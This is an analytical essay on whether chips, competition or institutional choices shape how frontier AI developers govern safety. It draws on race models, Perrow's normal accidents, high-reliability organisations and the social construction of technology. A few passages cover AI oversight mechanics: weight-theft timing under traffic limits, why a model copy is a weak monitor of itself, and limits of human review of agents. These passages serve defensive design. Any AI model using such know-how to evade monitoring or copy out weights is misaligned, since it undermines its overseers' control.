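In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Several AI executives had raised this question that September by calling for a slower pace. In the model, each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g*, on a scale where full speed is 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

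Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. The effective hazard is a single number for how dangerous it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for it, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

When the danger is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Each would earn more if both raced than if both stayed at the threshold, and either can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing forever.

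Between the cutoffs, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9. By their formulas, firms that start level at the threshold get a payoff of 0.40 if both keep to a safe pace and about 0.345 if both race, measured against current profits. A firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that always races gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing. So each firm races if it expects the other to race no matter what, and keeps to the safe pace if it expects the other to do the same. Since the technology, costs and profits are the same in both outcomes, the firms' expectations determine which one occurs.

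When the hazard is above 1, racing is so dangerous that a firm gains by spending some time at the safe pace even if its rival never slows down. All-out racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.8, they would be 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9, which previously allowed both all-out racing and pacing, would then rule out all-out racing.

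In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for its rival to catch up. It will not wait if it is too far past the safety threshold, because the models it has already built would stay dangerous during a pause and it would lose growth for a long time. A lead over rivals therefore gives a company less room to slow down than *Racing to the Precipice* suggests if the company has also moved far beyond what safety research can handle.

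In the one-off race of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's progress encourages gambling, but when companies can respond over time, it also lets them punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can hide a new model until they release it. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a large lead before its rival can react. AI developers are closer to this situation than to the one-off race, since they release models repeatedly and watch one another's releases.

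Still, Fudenberg and Koh model only two firms and assume that a disaster hurts both equally. An accident that ruined one developer, or mostly harmed the public, would give its rival less reason to hold back. They also assume that firms care only about profit, but note that firms that weighed harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. A charter that required directors to weigh such harm could turn a race into a stable slowdown, if rivals believed the directors would follow it.

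### Whether the outcome is already fixed

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, takes a much stronger position in its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*. The essay's central claim is that people discover, rather than create, the "tech tree", the order in which inventions make other inventions possible. The essay concludes that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. Luke Drago quotes the essay at length in *Technocalvinism* and replies to it.

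The essay's evidence is that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, often in several places. Mechanize estimates that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020; OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies. Mechanize accepts that societies can restrict nuclear power, but attributes this to substitutes such as coal and gas. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

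In an essay for Mechanize, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil put AI that fully replaces workers in the same class as nuclear weapons and argue that countries that refuse it will fall behind. In their view, developers can't really choose to build only tools that assist people, because they can only bring full automation sooner or leave it to others. The essay compares humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley.

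If this view is right, a company that refuses to build something changes little except who builds it. But the essay is about which technologies will exist. Countries with different political systems built nuclear weapons and set different rules about who could order their use, and many other countries that could have built them chose not to. Even if full automation is inevitable, the companies that achieve it could have different kinds of boards and different attitudes to an odd test result.

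Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He objects that Mechanize treats any technology that people delayed or never built as unimportant, so no example could count against the theory. He also gives cases of societies that did not adopt useful inventions. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, and the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but did not make them pull anything. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states. Drago attributes this to a lack of the kind of competition that produces states. That is close to what Dafoe would predict, since unusual arrangements last longer where rivals are weak or far away.

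Renewable energy is a better example for Drago's argument because it involved modern companies in direct competition. Governments and investors supported it for years before it could match fossil fuels on price. Companies still competed, but this support changed what they were rewarded for. Drago also points out that Google published the design behind today's language models when secrecy might have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with donors who expected no return. Those decisions sped up the technology, but both came before staying at the frontier cost billions of dollars a year.

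Drago adds that AI companies are short of talented researchers, and that one researcher turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. Competition to hire them can favour careful companies if enough researchers want to work there. Companies compete for staff as well as for customers and capital, so competition need not always work against those that restrain themselves.

Another objection to Mechanize is that a few events and people have an outsized influence on history. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. If he had followed protocol, a nuclear war might have destroyed the conditions for later inventions. An invention's effect also depends on where it appears. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed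 thousands of characters, so the invention changed less there than in Europe. A determinist can answer that digital type eventually overcame the problem. That answer defends the claim about where technology ends up but concedes that the timing can vary, and timing matters a great deal to a company trying to survive five years.

Determinists may also reply that premodern societies tell us little about modern industry. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, argues that no standard test of a "real" technological civilisation justifies leaving such cases out. If historians count only societies with monumental buildings and standing armies, finding that all of them had both proves nothing. Cahokia, in North America, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without writing. Surviving remains are also a misleading guide to what a society could build. In the second century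 the Kushans built wooden towers more than 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning later burned them to the ground.

Maas takes most seriously the view that capitalism changed how technology develops. He quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change became more predictable once an "economic force field" guided it. Maas replies that historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, so nobody can say which earlier paths were dead ends. That is a good reason to study earlier societies such as Cahokia, but Heilbroner's point still applies to AI companies, which compete for the same chips, staff and customers. Maas's cases show that many arrangements can work, but they are weaker evidence that an unusual one would survive alongside a well-funded rival.

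*Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, accepts much of Mechanize's premise but rejects its conclusion about choice. Its author thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because governing distant territories cost too much. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Similarly, a developer that holds back a model able to break into hospital computers may only delay the release of such a model by some company, but a one-year delay would give hospitals time to repair their systems.

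## The view that some technologies require certain organisations

Chips and competition affect a company through money. A technology might also require a particular kind of organisation to run it, regardless of who owns it or how much it earns. If frontier AI is like that, even a company with no rivals and unlimited funds would be constrained in its choice of governance.

### Winner on machines and authority

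The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this idea in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Some of his examples are machines that owners chose in order to win a dispute. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick installed costly new moulding machines in his harvester factory in Chicago. Their castings were worse and cost more than the old ones, and the company scrapped the machines after about three years. By then it had got rid of the skilled moulders who had organised the union. The machines had this political effect only because McCormick installed them for that purpose.

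Winner separates such cases from technologies that he considers political by nature. His strong claim is that some of these cannot work unless people maintain a particular form of authority around them. He thought the atom bomb was so lethal that even a democracy had to keep it under a rigid, centralised chain of command. His weaker claim is that a technology can suit one form of authority without requiring it. Supporters of solar power said it suited a decentralised society because households and towns could run their own panels, but a national utility can also own a large solar farm.

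For the strong claim, Winner drew on Engels's essay *On Authority*, written in 1872 against the anarchists. Engels argued that everyone in a cotton mill has to keep the steam engine's hours under any system of ownership. Yet he allowed that either an appointed delegate or a majority vote could set those hours. So running the mill requires a binding decision, but it doesn't require a particular person or group to make it. Alder, the invented AI developer, might likewise need someone who can halt a training run at any hour, but a non-profit, a trust or the founders could appoint that person's boss.

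Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that philosophers have applied Winner's question too narrowly, to individual devices and their immediate social effects. With AI, any need for a particular kind of organisation is more likely to come from the whole system than from the model alone. The model is a file, which needs no particular organisation, but serving it to millions of people takes data centres, engineers on call and rules about access.

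### What surveys of factories found

Winner argued from examples, but the sociologist Joan Woodward had already collected data on a related question in the 1950s, when she surveyed about 100 manufacturing firms in south Essex, east of London. Sewell and Phillips (2010) write in their *Introduction* to a book of essays in her honour that she worked at a technical college, in a research unit that aimed to improve industry through social science. The Ford plant at Dagenham dominated the area, but there were also many small workshops, so her team could compare very different kinds of production within a few miles.

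The team recorded how each firm organised itself, including its levels of management, the number of people under each supervisor and the amount of written communication. Woodward found a pattern when she grouped the firms by how they made things.

| Production | Example | Typical levels of management | Workers per first-line supervisor, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items and small batches | Equipment made to order | 3 | 23 |
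| Large batches and mass production | Cars | 4 | 48 |
| Continuous process | Oil refining | 6 | 15 |

Woodward found that the most successful firms tended to have a structure that matched their technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow sums up the result, "to put it crudely", as central control for routine work and decentralisation for the rest (*From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations*, 2010). *Organization Theory* (van Niekerk, 1979) says that successful mass producers followed the management rules of the day, but that Woodward's results gave other firms little reason to do the same. She concluded that there was no one best way to organise a business.

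Van Niekerk points out that firms with the same kind of technology still had several different structures. Unusual structures were possible, though a poor match between structure and technology seemed to cost a firm money. *Technology and organization*, a 2010 essay in the same book as Perrow's, credits Woodward with helping to counter technological determinism for this kind of reason. Her survey also left it uncertain whether firms prospered because their structure suited their machines, or had the time and money to reorganise because they were prospering.

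Van Niekerk describes two later studies that mostly agreed with Woodward's. Edward Harvey compared 43 industrial organisations in 1968 and found more levels of authority in firms whose products and methods changed little. William Zwerman repeated Woodward's survey on 55 firms around Minneapolis, but found no link between technology and the number of workers under a first-line supervisor. He also found that firms whose owners did not manage them tended to have more levels of management, an effect of ownership rather than technology.

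A research group in Birmingham studied 52 organisations, from toy makers to the public water department, and reached a different conclusion. In 1969 three of its members, Hickson, Pugh and Pheysey, tested the idea that technology strongly shapes structure and generally found no support for it. In the group's data, larger organisations had more specialised jobs, standard procedures and paperwork. Organisations that depended more on others, such as suppliers, concentrated authority more. Technology mainly affected jobs close to production.

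Hickson and his co-authors thought size could explain much of the disagreement with Woodward. In a workshop of 100 people, the machines affect nearly everyone's job. In a company of 5,000, they affect the production staff, while lawyers and accountants do much the same work whatever the company makes. Frontier developers now employ thousands of people, so on this evidence their technology should shape how a training team works more than how shareholders elect a board. The link between dependence and authority fits the economic view better, since AI developers depend heavily on cloud companies. But that link is a correlation among English organisations of the 1960s, few of which resembled an AI company.

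### Perrow's normal accidents

Woodward studied whether firms made money, while Perrow asked what sort of organisation could run a dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he concluded that no organisation could run some technologies safely.

Perrow's main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance, and a tag on the control panel hid a light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open while the panel indicated that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a post on the blog Understanding Society, quotes Perrow's conclusion that "the system caused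 the accident, not the operators".

Perrow blamed a combination of two properties. **Interactive complexity** means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expects or can quickly understand. **Tight coupling** means that one step follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. According to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US health agency, a tightly coupled process has to finish within a certain time once it has begun.

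Tight coupling requires central authority, because staff have no time to discuss what to do and must follow orders or drills at once. When interactions are complex, no drill covers what staff are seeing, so the people nearest the problem need local authority to investigate freely. A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority at the same time.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
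| **Simple, linear interactions** | Most manufacturing: central or local authority works | Dams: central authority works |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities: local authority works | Nuclear plants: the system needs both at once |

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He thought societies should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because no management reform would solve the problem. His view is a pessimistic version of Winner's strong claim, in which the technology requires an organisation that nobody can build.

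But engineers can change both the complexity and the coupling of a system. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft further apart.

Deciding which accidents count as normal is harder. In *Normal Accidents*, a retrospective article in The Montreal Review, Perrow excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he defines a normal accident as one that happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. This definition makes the theory difficult to test, since investigators can find someone who took a safety shortcut before almost any disaster.

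### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts did fieldwork on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a Californian electricity company. These **high-reliability organisations** seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible by running dangerous systems for years with very few serious accidents.

On the carriers, the researchers found a strict hierarchy that changed with the pace of work. During busy flight operations, sailors deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Officers also rewarded sailors for reporting bad news. In one well-known story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land and praised him at a ceremony the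 next day. So a crew can have both central and local authority if everyone knows when to switch between them.

The Berkeley group had chosen organisations with good records, which makes it hard to know whether less fortunate ones had the same habits. Air traffic control is also a doubtful counterexample if, as Perrow says, engineers had already loosened its coupling. The Navy could train constantly and stop flying without losing customers to a rival, whereas an AI company that halts a launch may lose some.

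Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching historical records on American nuclear weapons for near misses. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had money, discipline and many backup systems, and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

He found many of them. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop the planes.

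Backups also created new dangers. In 1968 a bomber with four hydrogen bombs was flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only the signal had failed. A fire broke out on board and the plane crashed a few miles from the base. If the plane had hit the radar, or if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for a Soviet attack.

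Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that fear of blame and a wish to protect reputations kept the military from learning as much as it could have. La Porte replied that his group had described how certain organisations work and had never promised that they would stay safe. The lack of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show who was right, because even if the chance of one had been 1% every year, there would have been a 64% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

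### Where frontier AI fits

Perrow's chart predates today's AI models, and their place on it depends partly on whether a developer is training a model or letting it act.

No engineer wrote the numerical values inside a model, and nobody can tell from them how it will respond to an unfamiliar request, which puts models on the complex side of the chart. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, warns that treating a large model as a single component hides the many parts, inputs and human decisions inside it. This opacity is almost unavoidable with current training methods, although research into how models work may reduce it. But developers choose what to connect to a model. One that drafts emails for a person to send has fewer ways to cause surprises than one that can read a company's inbox, change its database and pay its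 bills.

**Capabilities found only by testing.** AI developers have to test a model during or after training to find out what it can do, whereas the designer of a pump can calculate its maximum pressure before anyone builds it. No set of tests covers every use of a model. This limitation too is largely fixed for now, but it need not make the system tightly coupled. Staff save copies of the model during training, so they can pause and resume from the latest one. If Alder rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, stopping for 12 hours to investigate an odd result costs $2.4 million, which is small for a company that needs $30 billion a year. Alder can also choose how long to wait before its own staff, and then its customers, start using the new model.

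A model's weights, the values adjusted in training, form a file that anyone with access can copy. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty model from every customer, but it can't recall weights it has published. It can also slow the theft of weights on its servers by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 1.25 gigabytes a second, but about 28 hours if the developer limits traffic to 10 megabytes a second, which gives security staff time to notice.

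Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, so using one to check another can give less protection than it appears to, as with the bomber at Thule. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000. If an independent checker misses 10% of these cases, harm gets through in one task out of 10,000. If the checker is a copy that cannot detect half of the cases and misses 10% of the rest, harm gets through in about one task out of 1,800.

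An agent is a model that carries out a long series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, with little supervision. An early mistake can affect everything that follows before a person sees it, so agents come closest to Perrow's combination of complexity and tight coupling. Most of the coupling is a design choice. If an agent takes 300 actions in six hours, reviewing each for a minute would take a person five hours, which removes most of the benefit. But if only 12 of those actions delete data or send it outside the company, reviewing just those takes 12 minutes. Developers can also run the agent on a copy of the data so that staff can undo its changes.

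Human review has limits. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who supervise automation tend to lose concentration, as the safety driver did before one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a cyclist in 2018. A person who has approved 11 harmless actions may barely look at the twelfth. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whose work Kroll and colleagues draw on, recommends designing hazards out of a system where possible. For an agent, that could mean giving it no access to the payment system, so that nobody has to catch a bad payment. *High reliability organizations* contrasts Leveson's greater confidence with Perrow's pessimism.

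Frontier AI is therefore complex largely because of how developers train it, while much of its tight coupling comes from how they use it. A developer that trains slowly and keeps its agents on short tasks could give the staff who first see a problem the authority to investigate it. A developer that lets thousands of agents act at high speed moves towards the part of the chart where Perrow thought no organisation would work. Customers may prefer the second developer because its agents finish more work without asking. Competition would then push it towards a technology that is harder to govern, even though it could run the same model more safely.

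### Permission to stop

Staff's freedom to stop a dangerous process depends partly on culture. Kroll and colleagues argue that culture affects which safety actions staff can see, understand and regard as legitimate, but does not put them into effect by itself. Culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether the decision holds depends on whether the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes take a short-term loss to avoid a disaster.

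Their clearest example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Some engineers had warned repeatedly that launching in temperatures below the rockets' design limits raised the risk of failure. They could speak up, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. If an engineer at Alder reports an odd test result the evening before a launch, a good culture makes her manager more likely to listen, but someone still needs the authority to delay the launch.

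Much of Kroll and colleagues' evidence comes from disasters, so it has the opposite weakness to the Berkeley research. They can show that rushed work and ignored warnings came before accidents, but not how often companies with the same habits avoided one. But they also cite a success from the technology industry, the teams that keep large websites running.

These teams use an **error budget**, an agreed amount of failure. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team can delay new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they must then explain why in a written review. Kroll and colleagues think this works because the managers commit themselves before anyone knows which launch will be delayed.

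Alder could adopt a similar rule for safety tests without changing its chips or its models. But a website failure loses customers the same day, which gives managers a commercial reason to keep their promise, while a rare danger that harms people outside the company may cost it nothing for years. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

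## The view that people and institutions choose

The constructivists whom Dafoe compared with determinists call their approach the social construction of technology. For AI companies, it implies that chips and investors allow several kinds of governance, and that the outcome depends on which groups get their way.

### How the bicycle got its shape

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the method in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), with the bicycle as their main example. In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Pinch and Bijker asked who at the time thought the Ordinary needed improving, even though the modern bicycle now looks like an obvious improvement.

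Pinch and Bijker began with **relevant social groups**, each made up of people who attach the same meaning to an object. The Ordinary's riders were mostly "young men of means and nerve", who wanted it for sport. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes the bicycle, as these riders saw it, as a "macho machine". Women and older men saw the same bicycle as dangerous. Some people objected to bicycles altogether, and threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels. Pinch and Bijker call this variety of meanings **interpretive flexibility**.

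Each group had its own problems with the bicycle, and the solutions were not all technical. A woman who could not ride an Ordinary in a long skirt could ride a lower bicycle, or wear trousers if people stopped objecting to them.

An argument about a technology reaches **closure** when the groups involved no longer see a problem, even if nobody has solved it. Makers of one high bicycle, the Facile, advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The air tyre won acceptance as a solution to a different problem from the one John Dunlop had in mind. He offered it as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not consider vibration a problem, and the public thought the tyre ugly. When riders with air tyres began winning races, both groups came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. Pinch and Bijker point out that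 the racetrack was not necessarily the right test, since ordinary roads are different.

The "safety bicycle" took shape between 1879 and 1898. By 1898, people took low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

### Product, research object or hazard

A powerful AI model also means different things to different people. The groups below simplify what a researcher might find at a frontier developer.

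| What the model is | Who sees it this way inside the company | Who sees it this way outside | What they count as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Sales, product and finance staff | Business customers, investors | Delays, needless refusals, high running costs |
| A research object | Scientists studying how models work | University researchers | Too little access or compute for experiments |
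| A hazard | Safety testers, security staff | Regulators, hospitals that fear cyberattacks | Untested abilities, stolen weights |

Suppose a model at Alder gives an odd test result the evening before its launch. A product manager asks whether customers will notice, a scientist wants to run more experiments, and a safety tester wants to delay the launch. They all have the same model and chips, so whichever view the company treats as normal will shape its safety culture. *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* notes that one person can belong to several groups. A safety tester who owns shares in Alder may see the model as both a hazard and a product.

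An AI technique has already changed meaning in much the way the air tyre did. Partly to make AI safer, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT follow instructions well enough for the public to enjoy using it. Once the technique was a product feature, nobody had to defend its budget on safety grounds. But customer satisfaction became one of its main tests, and that is weak evidence about rare dangers.

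A materialist can reply that companies adopt the product-focused interpretation because it brings in the revenue to buy chips. To answer this, constructivists need cases in which a company adopted a less profitable interpretation and stayed at the frontier. They would also expect two developers in similar financial positions to handle the same test result differently if different groups had won the argument at each company.

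### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought choice was easier at some times than at others. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared how Chicago, Berlin and London built their electricity supply. Engineers in all three cities could use much the same equipment, but one private company came to dominate Chicago. London had dozens of small suppliers, largely because its local authorities guarded their powers. According to *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for years.

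Inventors also made institutional choices. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how Elmer Sperry, one of the inventors of the gyrocompass, often had to create a company as well as a device. He rarely found an established manufacturer willing to drop products it had already invested in. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were in a similar position when they designed institutions as well as models, a non-profit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

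Hughes also retells a medieval example from the historian Lynn White, whom he considers a determinist. The heavy plough of northern Europe needed eight oxen, and few peasants owned that many. They pooled their animals and land, and a village council coordinated the planting. AI developers also need more capital than their founders have, but the village gave authority to a council of peasants, while a company usually gives it to shareholders. People who need to pool resources can therefore share power in more than one way, even if they can't work alone.

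As a system grows, it acquires what Hughes called **technological momentum**. Factories, suppliers, government agencies, professional societies and university courses come to depend on it, and the people in them resist changes of direction. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, list Hughes's overlapping phases of system development as invention, transfer to new places, growth, momentum and finally a distinct regional style. They describe the influence of such systems as "soft determinism", which constrains people without dictating what they do. Hughes thought only something as large as a war could break a mature system's momentum. Others have found that social movements and regulation, together with new technology, can also break it.

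Momentum can make a choice much more expensive over time. Suppose Alder, in its second year, rents 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each and adopts a rule that would leave them idle for six months after a serious accident. A pause would cost about $8.8 million in rent. Once Alder has committed to spending $30 billion a year on compute, the same pause would cost $15 billion, about 1,700 times as much, before counting lost customers.

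Frontier AI has some of the marks of a mature system. Sovacool and colleagues say that large technical systems need billions or even trillions of dollars and reorganise the lives of many people. The cloud companies' spending already meets the first condition, and data centres commit them to land, power lines and long contracts. But developers replace chips after several years, whereas power stations last for decades. Most of the frontier AI companies are young and have already rewritten their governance documents more than once. The system seems to be in the growth phase, and its momentum seems to be building fastest in data centres and contracts. Charters and working habits are probably still easier to change than these.

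That makes early choices valuable, but lawmakers often miss the early period. *Momentum*, a page on Hughes's theory from Simon Fraser University, says that regulation in the West usually came after large systems had grown. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that people can't foresee the harm a technology will do while it is easy to change, and that by the time they can see the harm, change has become expensive.

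### Why companies copy one another

AI companies may publish similar safety frameworks for reasons other than similar technology or finances. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell accepted that competition can make organisations alike by removing inefficient ones, but argued that organisations in an established field also grow alike for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. They called this **institutional isomorphism** and identified three causes.

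Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that others depend on. Two AI developers that sell to the same government may write the same safety tests into their policies because an official asks for them. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Nobody knows how much testing is enough for a model that might help someone make a weapon, so a company can copy a respected rival's threshold and defend it as common practice. Normative pressure comes from shared training and careers. A safety researcher who moves from one developer to another brings the first one's methods and vocabulary.

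Similar outcomes across companies can therefore be poor evidence for the materialist views. Suppose ten developers have frameworks. If the rich ones keep expensive safeguards and the poor ones drop them, finances are a good explanation. If Alder and a highly profitable rival adopt the same wording within months of each other, including a threshold that makes no sense for Alder's models, copying is more likely. If copying is the cause, companies that exchange staff should also resemble each other more than companies that buy the same chips.

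The two kinds of explanation overlap when one organisation depends on another for money. DiMaggio and Powell expected a dependent organisation to become more like the one it depends on. A cloud company that demanded that Alder adopt certain safety rules would apply both economic and coercive pressure.

The timing of adoption also helps show why organisations adopt a practice. In a 1983 study of American cities, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found that a city's characteristics, such as size and population, helped predict whether it adopted civil service reform early on, but predicted later adoption much less well. This suggested that cities had come to adopt the reform because proper cities were expected to have it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often keep formal structures for legitimacy while their daily work goes on separately. An AI company that adopts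 a framework for this reason may not follow it closely. Companies can also copy a document faster than they can develop the safety culture that made it work at the first company.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are among the best-known current opponents of technological determinism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they make rejecting it a core premise. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect AI to have profound effects but think nobody can predict them from the technology alone.

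Narayanan and Kapoor argue that several stages separate a new AI capability from its effects on society. A company builds a model and turns it into a product. Users learn to work with the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt, which can take much longer. People can intervene at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of capability development matters less than many fear, because AI's benefits and risks appear at deployment rather than during development. They apply this conclusion even to models that improve their own design, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system.

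If this view is right, a weak board at an AI company is less alarming, because hospitals, banks, courts and regulators still make their own decisions. But the argument works less well for risks that arise before release, such as a developer's internal use of a model or the theft of its weights. For those risks, the company's own governance may be the only way to intervene.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies, since a slow transformation can still be a new kind of transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction", which makes it harder to test. One of their own examples shows that institutions can be as hard to change as machines, since air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century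 technology despite the enormous costs. Slow institutions can hold back a technology, but their slowness also makes deliberate reform difficult.

### Researchers who could bargain for safety

Staff may also be able to influence how AI companies are run. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, written in early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that researchers have more power over these companies than people assume. One technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown, but standout researchers could still earn $5 million or more a year. *Researchers United?* suggests that researchers use their scarcity to demand a board seat or the creation of a works council, a formal body through which staff advise management.

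Suppose 15 leading researchers at Alder threaten to resign unless safety testers get a board seat. If they left, half of Alder's 100,000 rented chips would do no useful work for three months, which would cost about $216 million. Alder should grant the seat if it expects the seat to cost less than that. But it could instead offer each researcher $10 million to stay and drop the demand, for a total of $150 million. The researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce, but whether they use it to get more safety or more pay depends on their convictions.

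Brookings argues that staff have less reason than executives to maximise the share price, but this is doubtful when shares make up much of staff pay. Staff may also use their power against formal oversight, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to leave and won the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed. Brookings concedes that leaders control the budgets and that others replace staff who resign. Staff could also lose power if AI models take over more of the research that few people can now do.

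### Competing to be safer

Researchers who leave an AI company can found their own. Brookings says that start-ups such as Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, show that other approaches are viable and put pressure on their founders' former employers. Anthropic's leaders call their version of this strategy a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safeguard, customers and researchers reward the company, and rivals copy the safeguard to avoid looking worse.

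This reverses an assumption of the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, in which precautions always lower a team's chance of winning. Suppose that hospitals and banks spend $20 billion a year on AI models. Alder starts a testing programme that costs $0.6 billion a year and wins another tenth of this market, worth $2 billion. If Alder keeps 40% of that revenue after the cost of serving the new customers, it earns $0.8 billion, a net gain of $0.2 billion once the testing is paid for. A rival then copies the programme and wins back the customers it lost. Neither company is now better off than it was at the start, but if one of them dropped the testing, it would save $0.6 billion and lose $0.8 billion, so keeping the safer practice is cheaper for both.

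If customers can't tell whether the tests took place, the company that drops them saves $0.6 billion and loses nothing. The theory therefore works best for safeguards that buyers can see and that protect the buyers themselves. It applies less to a test of whether a model could help someone start an epidemic, because most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the model. Companies can still copy such a test from each other through shared staff or government expectations, but they can copy a retreat in the same way, since a company that weakens a pledge makes it easier for others to weaken theirs.

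A company that starts building frontier AI to set an example also adds a competitor. People who fear a technology can speed up its development by trying to build it before someone worse does. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary recalls Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build a bomb before Germany did, though Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

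### Winner's objection and the reply

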